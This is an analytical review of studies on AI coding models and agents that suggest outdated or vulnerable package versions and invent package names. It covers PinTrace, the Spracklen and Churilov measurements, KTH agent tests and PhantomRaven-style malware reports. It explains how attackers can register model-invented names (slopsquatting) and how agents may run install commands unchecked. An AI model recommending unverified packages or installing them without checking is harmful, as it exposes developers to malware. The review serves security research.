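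Some failures were conflicts, in which two named versions needed incompatible releases of a third package. Others occurred because the named versions were old. Python 3.12, for example, removed distutils, a module that older packages need for installation. The researchers repeated the BigCodeBench test on other versions of Python. Under the inline prompt, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers were compatible on the older Python 3.10, 34% on 3.12 and 14% on 3.14.

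To test whether the versions caused installation failures, the researchers took tasks that had failed to install and contained no vulnerable versions. They kept the code fixed and replaced the failing version with one of the three releases before or after it. This made 17% to 55% of the tasks installable, depending on the model. The researchers call this proof that versions are the primary cause, which is too strong for GPT-5.4, where the change fixed only 11 of 64 tasks. The true shares are presumably higher, though, because the search tried only nearby releases and at most 40 combinations per task.

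A model can also name a version that installs and then call functions that the version lacks. *VersiCode* (2024) specifies the version and asks the model for code that fits it. GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard coding benchmarks, according to a summary by Wang, Wu and colleagues.

A developer, or an agent that runs its code, will notice a failed installation within seconds. Vulnerable versions that install without errors are a bigger worry. Under the inline prompt, 26% of GPT-5.4's answers were both compatible and vulnerable, by the study's broad definition of vulnerable. The figure for MiniMax-M2.5 was 8%, mainly because so few of its answers worked.

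### Cutoff or frequency

The usual explanation for why models name old versions is that their training data ended before the newer ones came out. If that were the main cause, models would name releases that were current shortly before their cutoffs, models with later cutoffs would name later releases, and most of the flaws in those releases would have become known after the cutoff.

The PinTrace results go against all three predictions. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B, which had the latest cutoff, had the longest lag. Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs in the versions a model named were public before its cutoff.

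Wang, Wu and colleagues propose that a model's choice of version depends on how often that version appears in its training text. The longer a version has been out before the training cutoff, the more time it has had to appear in tutorials, forum answers and other people's manifests. If `requests==2.31.0` appears thousands of times and its successor a few dozen times, the model will tend to write the first. Researchers have also had more time to find flaws in older versions.

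Earlier research on training data makes this plausible. Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a model's effective cutoff for a source often differs a lot from the reported one, partly because new crawls of the web contain a lot of old text. *Set the Clock* (2024) reports that models' answers to questions whose answers change over time are scattered across years.

Frequency alone doesn't quite explain the table. If people kept writing about new releases at a steady rate, the most common version would advance with the cutoff, and every model would have roughly the same lag. But four of the five models have median dates between March and July 2023, although their cutoffs are spread over 21 months. For the most common version to change so little, there would have to be less text about later releases.

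There are some signs of that. Stack Overflow had about 183,000 new questions a month in 2020 and at most 18,000 in 2025, according to figures cited by the PinTrace researchers. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the points where their scores dropped. Twelve models from nine companies did noticeably worse on events after February 2023, and nearly all of them dropped again at a later date. If models know less about the period from early 2023 onward, that would fit the PinTrace dates well, but a drop shared by so many models might also come from the choice of questions. The PinTrace dates could also arise because later models were trained on code that earlier models wrote with 2023 versions in it, which none of these studies tests.

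The evidence against the cutoff explanation is weaker than it looks because six of the ten cutoffs are uncertain. The developers don't publish them, so the researchers asked the models. These six include both ends of the range, Kimi-K2.5 with 9 months and Qwen3.5-397B with 31.

Models are bad at stating their own cutoff dates. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its scores dropped and almost three years before the date OpenAI states. They did not test Kimi-K2.5, but its predecessor, Kimi K2, did well on questions about events up to January 2025. If K2.5's knowledge is at least as recent, its lag is 18 months or more.

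Other corrections would move the cutoffs earlier. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured when models' knowledge of dated economic facts, such as inflation rates and share prices, falls off. DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge fell off in the third quarter of 2024, while PinTrace uses the model's own answer of May 2025. Pęzik and colleagues place the end of Llama-4-Scout's knowledge in March 2024, five months before the published cutoff that PinTrace uses.

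The Qwen3.5 figure needs the most caution. The model was released on 15 February 2026, and its self-reported cutoff of January 2026 would leave only a month to train it and prepare it for release. If its data ended in December 2024, the cutoff given by the older Qwen3 models, its lag would be 18 months, in line with theirs. The finding that the newest cutoff goes with the longest lag thus depends on one model's self-reported cutoff.

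The argument is more robust if it uses release dates, which are public. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends treating a model's release date as the strict upper limit on what it can have learned, because the real cutoff can be some months later than the stated one. The two Qwen3 models came out in July 2025, and the versions they named had median dates of March and May 2023. Qwen3.5-397B came out seven months later, but the versions it named had a median date of June 2023, only one to three months later than the Qwen3 medians.

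The result for GPT-5.4 is evidence against this. Its median version is from about April 2024, at least nine months later than those of the other four models, so some developers may have found ways to train on newer material or to make their models use it. The training cutoff also still limits how recent a version a model can name, and the frequency explanation implies only that models usually name versions from well before the cutoff.

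Wrong cutoffs may also explain an odd result in the lag data. Eight of the ten models named a few versions released after their cutoffs, up to 3.75% of the total. The most widespread was numpy 2.2.5, released in April 2025, which was named by six models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. The researchers conclude that the models guessed the next number in the series. But five of the six models came out in July 2025 or later, and the cutoffs for four of those five came from the models themselves. These models may have seen numpy 2.2.5 in their training data. The sixth, Llama-4-Scout, came out on 5 April 2025 and probably guessed.

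The timing of the advisories is good evidence that models could have avoided many of the flaws, but it depends on the same cutoffs. A later cutoff puts more CVEs in the past, and Qwen3.5-397B has the highest share, 91%. The percentages also count each CVE once per model, however many answers it affected, so one very old release with dozens of flaws counts for more than a popular one with a single flaw. Even with an advisory in its training data, a model would have to connect it to the version number it is about to write in order to avoid the flaw, and in the same study a plain instruction to avoid vulnerable versions barely changed the results.

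Another, simpler explanation is that models might write old versions because the questions are old. Most PinTrace questions predate 2023, and a question from 2020 may contain code that only works with library versions from that time. Wang and colleagues' earlier results on deprecated functions suggest that models follow such cues closely. The researchers don't break down the lag by the year of the question, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't explain all of the lag, since the models' median versions are newer than three-quarters of the questions.

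Nobody has yet directly measured how often version numbers appear in the training text. For a model with public training data, researchers could count how often each release of the requests library appears and check whether the model writes the most common one. They could also ask each model for the newest release of a library it can name and the release it would use. Models often contain information that they don't give in their answers. In Qian and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, GPT-5 picked the right answer for 61% of the facts it had said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. If a model can name a 2025 release when asked for the newest but writes a 2023 release in its code, training it on more recent data will not help much.

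PinTrace also doesn't compare models with human developers, who use old versions too. A model that copied developers' manifests would name versions that were already outdated at its training cutoff for that reason alone. The study shows that models' default versions are old and often vulnerable, but it can't show that they are worse than the versions people on Stack Overflow were using.

### Other languages and newer models

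PinTrace covers only Python, and its newest model dates from March 2026. The best evidence on later models and other languages comes from Sharma and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as agents in six ecosystems in autumn 2026. The agents could look versions up, and most of the results concern whether they did, but some versions came from memory. In GitHub Actions, neither agent looked anything up, and both declared an old version in all 30 of their runs. A typical line was `actions/checkout@v4`, when the latest release was v7.0.1. In Java projects, DeepSeek often wrote library versions without checking them. It wrote 5.11.4 for the testing library junit-jupiter in all three runs of one task, when the latest was 6.1.3.

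In these examples, as in the PinTrace results, the model gave the same version number each time, and that version was at least one major version behind. The examples come from ten tasks per ecosystem, and the researchers did not compare the versions with the models' cutoffs, so they can't show which of the two explanations is right. They do show that Opus 5.5, a much newer model, still writes old versions when it relies on memory.

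Li and Gao included vulnerable library versions among the faults they looked for in JavaScript code written by models. They also cite a figure that 37% of websites use at least one JavaScript library version with known vulnerabilities. That figure isn't a fair baseline for the versions a model names today, because it includes websites regardless of when their developers chose the versions.

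## Invented package names: how often they occur and whether attackers register them

Besides suggesting old versions of real packages, models invent package names such as numpyfast. Attackers can register these names, which is called slopsquatting. The attack works only if a model suggests the same name again after the attacker registers it, so the risk depends on both how often models invent names and how often they repeat them.

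### The first large measurement

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Three were commercial (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and 13 were open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions about Python or JavaScript. For the other half, a model turned descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language's registry into coding tasks. The tested models wrote 576,000 code samples.

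Import statements name modules, which can have different names from the packages that contain them. For example, `import sklearn` loads a module from the scikit-learn package. The researchers therefore ignored import statements and collected package names in three ways. They read the install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. Finally, they showed the model the original prompt and asked which packages the task needed. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages they saved on 10 January 2024.

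By this test, 440,445 of the 2.23 million names (19.7%) did not exist. The commercial models averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%. People still quote the overall figure, as in the title of Churchill (2026), *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, but it mostly reflects 13 open models that are now more than two years old.

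Few of the invented names looked like typing errors. Of the 76,489 distinct Python package names the models invented, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Names of real npm packages, which the models wrongly offered for Python, made up 8.7%. Only 0.17% were names of packages that used to be on PyPI.

To see whether invented names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. They ran this test only in Python and on four of the models. The names that came back every time would interest an attacker, who could find them by running the same prompts a few times.

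### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 answers, one from each model for each prompt. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces the figures in the first three.

Churilov collected names from install commands and import statements and removed those that could not be package hallucinations. For each remaining name, Churilov queried each live registry in two ways and repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four responses agreed. Churilov also used package creation dates to identify names registered after the model's answer, and still counted those as invented.

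The table gives the results in percent. Its last column includes both refusals and answers that contained no usable code.

| Model | Invented, all package mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
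| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

About one answer in 30 to 47 contained an invented name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The differences per mention between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are small and could be due to chance.

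All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2% in the older study. Churilov concludes that the best models have not improved on this measure since 2024. That may be right, but the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models to list packages, which probably draws out more names than a coding task does, while Churilov took only the names that appeared in the answers. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. However, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting and the two Claude models without extended thinking, so these three might do better with more reasoning. All five models are also older than Claude Opus 5.5, which Sharma and colleagues tested on package versions.

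The gap between open and commercial models has closed in Churilov's data, but the only open model among the five is DeepSeek V3.2, which is large. Small open models still invent names far more often. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They asked only for a list of packages. Rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral-7b to 47.9% for Qwen-1.5b. In the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop therefore can't assume a rate in the 3.6% to 5.0% range.

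Both large studies found more invented names for newer topics. Half of the prompts concern questions and packages that were popular in 2023, and the other half concern older ones. Spracklen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' training cutoffs. Churilov's five newer models invented 3.10% of the names they gave for Stack Overflow questions from 2023 and 2.28% for older questions. Training cutoffs can't be the main reason in 2026, because the newer models' training data presumably extends well past 2023. A simpler explanation is that less text mentions the newer packages, which is also the most likely reason why models name old versions.

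In the older study, 21.3% of JavaScript package names and 15.8% of Python package names were invented. In Churilov's study, however, every model invented Python names more often than JavaScript names, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov suggests this is because Python's naming habits are less uniform, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

I'd put at least as much weight on method.

 

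Churilov counted import statements, which the older study ignored, and in Python a module's name often differs from its package's name. Churilov used a public table of about 1,157 import names to remove such mismatches, but rarer ones still count as inventions and can only raise the Python rate. Of the small models that Djire and colleagues tested, three invented package names more often in Python, four did so more often in JavaScript, and one had the same rate in both.

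### Errors that inflate the rate

Churilov's earlier versions reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and the corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 296 of 1,394 supposedly invented mentions. Most of the 296 fall into three groups:

- **Import names (189).** The code correctly imported a module from a real package with a different name. Churilov kept a name in the count if it also appeared in an install command, because the package manager fetches whatever is registered under that exact name.
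- **Impossible names (44).** The registry's own rules would reject the name, for example because it contains a space, so no attacker could register it.
- **Outdated lists (51).** The package existed when the model named it but was missing from the saved list of packages.

The import rule covers only Python, so similar errors may remain for JavaScript. The web framework Ember, for example, supplies modules such as `@ember/service` from inside its main package, so a program can import it correctly even though npm has no package by that name. Four Ember names account for 148 of Churilov's remaining invented mentions.

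Djire and colleagues found another error. Tests that compare names only with PyPI count standard library modules, such as Python's `os` and `json`, as invented, because these modules come with the language and aren't in the registry. With default settings, this raised the small models' average measured rate of invented names in Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. The largest overestimate for Python, 9.4 points, came when the models reviewed and revised their own lists. For Ruby, the largest was 2.5 points.

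Subtracting 9.4 points from other studies' rates would be wrong. The error was that large because Djire and colleagues asked small models only for a list of packages, and the models included some standard modules. In Churilov's data, no candidate name was a standard module. The older study's 5.2% rate for commercial models is too low to contain a 9.4-point error.

Errors can also make the rate too low. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker might have registered some invented names before they saved their package lists. Their test would count those names as real, so the rate would leave out the most dangerous ones. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) is meant to avoid this by checking a package's metadata as well as its name, so it can reject a package even if the registry lists it.

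Measured rates of invented package names can depend more on the test method than on the model. The security researcher Bar Lanyado earlier measured rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models.

### Names that several models invent

In the older study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models, which suggests that an attacker would have to target each model separately. In Churilov's study, however, all five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but, by Churilov's counts, 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

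An attacker could find the shared names cheaply, since Churilov's run cost about $1,160 in model fees. But an outsider can't register all of them. Only the Ember organization can publish under the prefix used by the four Ember names, and registries refuse some names that are too close to existing ones. In April 2026 Churilov sent an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. They found that an outsider could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov has not repeated the estimate for the corrected list.

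Of the shared names, 54 (more than half) are one character away from a registered package, and they account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. An attacker could end up with some of these names by registering common misspellings of popular packages, without consulting a model. For this group, slopsquatting mostly adds new victims to an existing attack, typosquatting.

Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. One is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and all the models learn from similar text. The other is that models may extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Neither has been tested. Churilov took only one answer per prompt and so could not measure recurrence, which means the 43% recurrence figure still comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

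### Whether anyone registers the names

On 30 April 2026, one day after sending the list of invented names privately to PyPI and Socket, Churilov accidentally uploaded it to a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. This allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan for comparing the published names with names that had never been public.

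The main comparison matched the published names, by length and frequency, with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Across all 2,282 names, about 1% of each group had been registered (1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones).

The test could detect only a very large effect. If 1% of names get registered anyway, publication would have had to raise the share to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the comparison with all unpublished names, the 95% confidence interval includes an increase of up to 4.2 points, which would be roughly five times the normal rate. Attackers may also never have seen the list, since people downloaded the archived version only 20 times and there was one public copy of the repository. Anyone who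 wanted such names could also get them directly from the models, which makes publication less important.

The 1% is also hard to interpret because the study has no comparison group of plausible names that no model invented. Honest developers register thousands of sensible names, and some will match a model's guess. Of the 25 registered names, 22 were unpublished names whose package contents Churilov did not inspect. Another belonged to an empty package whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and the only registered name from the published list also belonged to an empty package. The last was on npm, where somebody published malware under the name after Churilov's runs and npm removed it.

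At least 23 other names that the models suggested had a history of malware. Thirteen were npm names where npm had replaced a malicious package with an empty placeholder, and ten were PyPI names with malware records from before 2026. Models can therefore recommend a name after the registry has removed the malware, but these cases don't show that the attackers got the names from models, since some may have been ordinary misspelling attacks that left traces in the training data. The npm placeholders block new uploads, and Socket classed the one on Churilov's earlier list as unexploitable.

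### Demonstrations and attacks

Researchers have shown that people and programs will install packages with invented names. Lanyado registered a harmless package under one such name. According to the security company Aikido, it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions of one of its public repositories.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, describes an invented package name that spread without any attacker's help. Eriksen traced it to a single upload in October 2025 of 47 model-written "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. At least two of them included a command to run a package whose name blends those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained the command. Eriksen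 registered the name to keep attackers from taking it.

Of the 237 repositories, about 100 are direct copies of the original, and one user had pasted the file into more than 30 projects, so a model needed to invent the name only once. After the first day, when scanners and mirrors download every new package, Eriksen's placeholder got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, which is plausible but hard to prove from download counts. The explanation fits a result from Djire and colleagues, who found that the small models' rates of invented names rose by up to 45 points when prompts contained made-up package names.

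Real malware attacks are better documented than any link between them and models. In October 2025 Koi Security reported PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages that stole developers' credentials. The company said the attacker chose names that models invent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* gives a total of 86,434 downloads. Eriksen's figures suggest that a new npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day even with no real users, so automated downloads explain part of that total, but probably not most of it.

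Misal and Raj (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, found 88 more packages from the same campaign. According to SC Media's *Dozens of info-stealing npm packages spread in new PhantomRaven attack waves*, the packages imitated established projects such as Babel. A developer could install such an imitation by mistake without a model suggesting it. Misal and Raj later added that a known security researcher had allegedly made the packages, but they still classify the packages as malware because of how they behave.

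The evidence linking a larger August 2026 campaign to models is even weaker. Despite its headline, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the same description. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a more specific account, in which the attacker combined recurring terms such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) with other words, apparently by an automated process. None of these reports compares the names with those that models suggest.

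The closest reported case to an actual victim is second-hand. Churchill writes that an agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, using an invented name that an attacker had already registered. The engineer looked at the package's source on GitHub, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

None of these sources identifies anyone who installed malware because a model had invented its name. Such cases would be hard to spot, because the victim would see an ordinary malicious package and might not remember where the name came from. The evidence shows that the attack is possible and cheap and that criminals publish hundreds of malicious packages, but not that they have profited from invented names.

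### Whether agents invent fewer names

The rates above all come from models that could only write an answer. An agent can run the install command and, if it fails, pick another package. One small test in Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compares the two directly. Park gave models without tools 100 web development tasks, each of which combined several specialised areas and asked for the latest Python libraries. Most answers contained no invented names, but some had two to four.

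Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in three coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex CLI produced roughly half as many invented names as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, produced even fewer, but still some.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Park selected the tasks on which the models had done worst, and some of those results were due to chance and would not have recurred in a second run, even without tools. In Spracklen and colleagues' test, 39% of invented names never recurred. Park's count also seems to include import names, since one of the report's examples of an invented name is the module name of OpenTelemetry, a real monitoring toolkit whose packages have longer names. Ten tasks run by hand on tools from 2025 can't give a rate for current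 agents, and Churilov did not test agents.

A more basic problem with judging agents by their finished code is that trying to install packages removes the harmless invented names from that code and leaves the dangerous ones. Installing an unregistered name fails, but once an attacker registers it, installing it may run malware immediately. An agent may also run the install command without a person reading it first, which Park notes is possible in Codex CLI's automatic mode.

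The useful measure is therefore how often agents try to install a name that doesn't exist, whether or not the name ends up in the manifest. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) measures something similar for GitHub repositories. Users often ask an assistant to copy a repository by its name alone, and the model has to supply the owner. Models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending repositories, and commercial coding assistants went on to run download commands with the wrong owner in them. Owners' names are much harder to guess than package names, so the 92% figure is weak evidence about packages. But the study does show that an agent with a terminal can act on an invented name before checking it.

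## Experiments with agents that can query package registries

Sharma and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether agents with a terminal look up current versions without being told to. They ran every task both with and without their tool YUL installed. The runs without YUL show what the agents do by default.

### Sixty tasks in six ecosystems

The researchers started from the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems: PyPI, npm, Maven, GitHub Actions, Go and Cargo (Rust's package manager). For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line request for a feature that the package would help with, and the researchers reviewed the requests by hand. The requests don't mention dependencies or manifests. One is for a new Python project that does heavy matrix computations, and an agent given this request can use NumPy or write the arithmetic itself.

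Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times, for 180 runs per agent. The researchers kept only the runs in which the agent declared the expected package, and compared each declaration with the package's latest release on 2 October 2026. Opus added no dependency in 34 runs and DeepSeek in 40, and one more DeepSeek run timed out.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
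|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Maven | 6 of 30 (20%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Go | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for more than half of both agents' stale runs. When GitHub Actions and Maven are excluded, 6 of 86 Opus runs (7%) and 5 of 79 DeepSeek runs (6%) are stale, so the agents differ noticeably only on Java projects.

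The overall rates depend on every ecosystem having ten tasks. A JavaScript project might have 40 npm packages and three actions. If agents handled it as they handled these tasks, about three of its 43 declarations would be stale, far below 29%.

The zero for npm is weak evidence, though. It comes from only three of the ten tasks, probably because many of the most downloaded npm packages are tiny utilities that an agent can replace with a few lines of its own code. If Opus's true rate were 28%, nine runs would still produce no stale versions about one time in twenty.

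Opus had 14 stale runs in each of the three repetitions, and DeepSeek had 18, 19 and 17, so the same tasks probably went wrong each time. This makes all of the rates less precise than they would be with the same number of independent runs. Opus failed about 4 of the 39 tasks outside GitHub Actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 24% when tasks are counted instead of runs. The gap between the agents on Maven is two tasks in ten versus six or seven, and some of that could be chance.

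### Where the version numbers came from

Sharma and colleagues also read the transcripts, which explain most of the differences between ecosystems. In Go, Cargo, npm and PyPI, both agents usually let a package manager command fill in the version (`go get`, `cargo add`, `npm install` and `uv add`). In a few Python runs, the agents typed an open-ended range by hand. In the stale Cargo runs, an agent typed the version number itself.

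GitHub Actions has no such command, and neither agent looked up releases, although both could have. In one run with YUL installed, DeepSeek checked the releases that YUL suggested against GitHub's tags.

Java projects fall in between. In 24 of its 30 runs, Opus read the current release from a metadata file on Maven Central before writing Maven's manifest, pom.xml, and it looked up build plugins as well as libraries. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in 14 of its 30 runs, mostly for the version of Spring Boot, a web framework, and wrote the other libraries' versions from memory.

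The agent that looked up more versions had far fewer stale ones, but this is only a correlation. The study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because Opus ran only in Claude Code and DeepSeek only in OpenCode. The researchers also didn't run either agent with lookups disabled. Still, the Python results fit the explanation that lookups reduce stale versions. The models that Wang and colleagues tested on PinTrace had no tools and often named releases from 2023, whereas neither agent declared a stale version in any of the 44 valid Python runs at KTH.

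Looking up versions did not always lead DeepSeek to the newest release. It twice used Maven Central's search service, whose index was out of date and listed Spring Boot 3.5.3 and version 1.18.38 of the Lombok library as the newest releases. In another run it found that the latest release of MySQL's Java connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

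### Old versions chosen on purpose

In other stale runs, the agents had a good reason to choose an old version. Both agents sometimes pinned version 0.24 of golang.org/x/tools, a Go library, because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, they chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 in most runs. DeepSeek found its version by building the project with older and older Kotlin releases.

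As many as half of Opus's 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions may have been deliberate choices that a careful developer might also have made. This estimate assumes that the Kotlin task accounts for up to three of Opus's six stale Maven runs, and that the golang.org/x/tools task accounts for its stale Go runs. Each agent had exactly one stale Go run per repetition, which is what one awkward task would produce.

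Upgrading to the latest release can also be difficult. *DEPBENCH*, a benchmark from Monash University and Microsoft, measures whether agents can upgrade dependencies, which is a different skill from choosing a version. According to *Update from Hell* (2026), the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, solved 104 of 203 tasks. An agent that always chose the newest release would sometimes attempt an upgrade it couldn't finish.

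### What the stale counts measure

Sharma and colleagues measured staleness but did not check the versions against security advisories, so their counts don't show how many of the 96 stale runs added a known flaw. DeepSeek's old JUnit version is a much smaller worry than an old version of a web framework, because JUnit normally runs only during testing.

The 100% for GitHub Actions also sounds worse than it is. The agents wrote floating tags such as `actions/checkout@v4`. Maintainers conventionally move such a tag to each new 4.x release, so `@v4` behaves more like an npm range than a pin on one version. A project that uses the tag keeps getting fixes for as long as the maintainers make them for version 4.

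Two other features of the method push the counts down:

- The researchers scored only the expected package in each run. In one DeepSeek run with YUL installed, the agent declared four outdated actions, and the run counted once.
- They read only the manifest, so they would have missed cases where a lockfile or an old compiler held the installed version back.

The choice of packages could bias the result either way. The most downloaded packages have plenty of documentation and well-known install commands, which should help an agent, but they also have the most old tutorials, which should hurt an agent that relies on memory. The study didn't include narrow tasks that need an obscure library, where the results might differ. It also didn't include human developers, who presumably copy `@v4` from their old projects too.

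### Two tests with worse results

A smaller test by the same group shows that the rate can change a lot with the setup. CHAINS (2026), KTH's project on software supply chains, gave Claude Code 20 short prompts for small projects and compared the versions it used with the registries as of 28 July 2026. Claude Code wrote an exact pin to an outdated version in nine cases: all five that used Maven, three of the five that used requirements.txt, and one of the five that used pyproject.toml, a newer Python manifest.

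By the definition in the later paper, the count would be 12, because three of the ranges excluded the latest release. React's `^18.3.1` rules out 19.2.8, and `pandas>=2.2,<3` rules out 3.0.5. The third range, `numpy>=1.26,<2.0`, excludes everything from numpy 2.0 onward, which came out in June 2024. (CHAINS treats that range as harmless, apparently by mistake.)

Claude Code wrote a stale declaration in six of ten Python cases in the pilot, but in none of 21 valid Python runs in the later study. A different model or different prompts could explain the change. Claude Code also wrote or edited the Python manifest directly in all ten pilot cases, but mostly ran `uv add` in the later study. In the three pilot npm cases where it ran `npm install`, it got current versions.

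Chen (2026), of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, reports that the requirements.txt files a popular coding model, identified only as "Model A", wrote for Python web projects almost always contained package versions from 2023 or earlier. Chen's team then used the model in a mainstream coding tool to build and deploy a complete web application. The application included an outdated component with a critical SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker read the database by sending crafted input.

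The 2023 dates match the PinTrace results well. But Chen doesn't say how many runs "almost always" is based on, and the article promotes the lab's own plugin for catching such versions. The article is better evidence that an agent can ship a vulnerable application this way than of how often that happens.

### The Endor Labs figures

*State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), from the security company Endor Labs, reports much worse results. Of the dependency versions that coding agents imported, 49% had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist. Only about one in five was safe, meaning that it existed and had no known vulnerability. The tests covered PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform.

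Both headline percentages are the upper ends of ranges. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives 44% to 49% for vulnerable versions, depending on the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has worked with Endor Labs on a blog post, gives 15.5% to 33.7% for nonexistent versions. According to the newsletter, the researchers ran three leading models in the coding tool Cursor, with and without tools that supply outside data.

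The headline figures probably describe the agents without those tools, because if 49% of versions are vulnerable and 34% don't exist, 17% remain, which is close to one in five. With tools, 57% of the versions were safe. This is the most direct comparison of agents' version choices with and without tools. The gain is large, but 43% of versions were still vulnerable or nonexistent.

*80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* calls the tools "security tools", while Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Hidden Dependency Risk of AI-Written Code* calls them "generic tools" that the agents reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. If the second description is right, the improvement came from ordinary lookups and did not require a specialised security product.

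In *The AI Coding Arms Race is Transforming Software*, an episode of the Modern CTO podcast, Henrik Plate, the report's first author, gave one reason why the tools didn't help more. He had read the exchanges between the models and the tools, and the models often failed to call a tool even after repeated instructions in capital letters, or called it wrongly and then repeated the mistake. A year later, the agents in the KTH test ran package manager commands without being told to. Newer models may be better at this, but nobody has run both generations on the same tasks.

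Endor Labs' 49% isn't comparable to the 29% and 39% from Sharma and colleagues at KTH. Endor Labs measured the share of all versions that were vulnerable, while the KTH figures are the share of runs in which one particular package was stale.

People also misuse the 34% figure. It refers to versions, so it presumably includes nonexistent versions of real packages. But Endor Labs' *Hallucinated Packages* (2026), a blog post about invented package names, lists it as the share of recommended dependencies that are hallucinated, in the same table as Spracklen and colleagues' rate for invented names.

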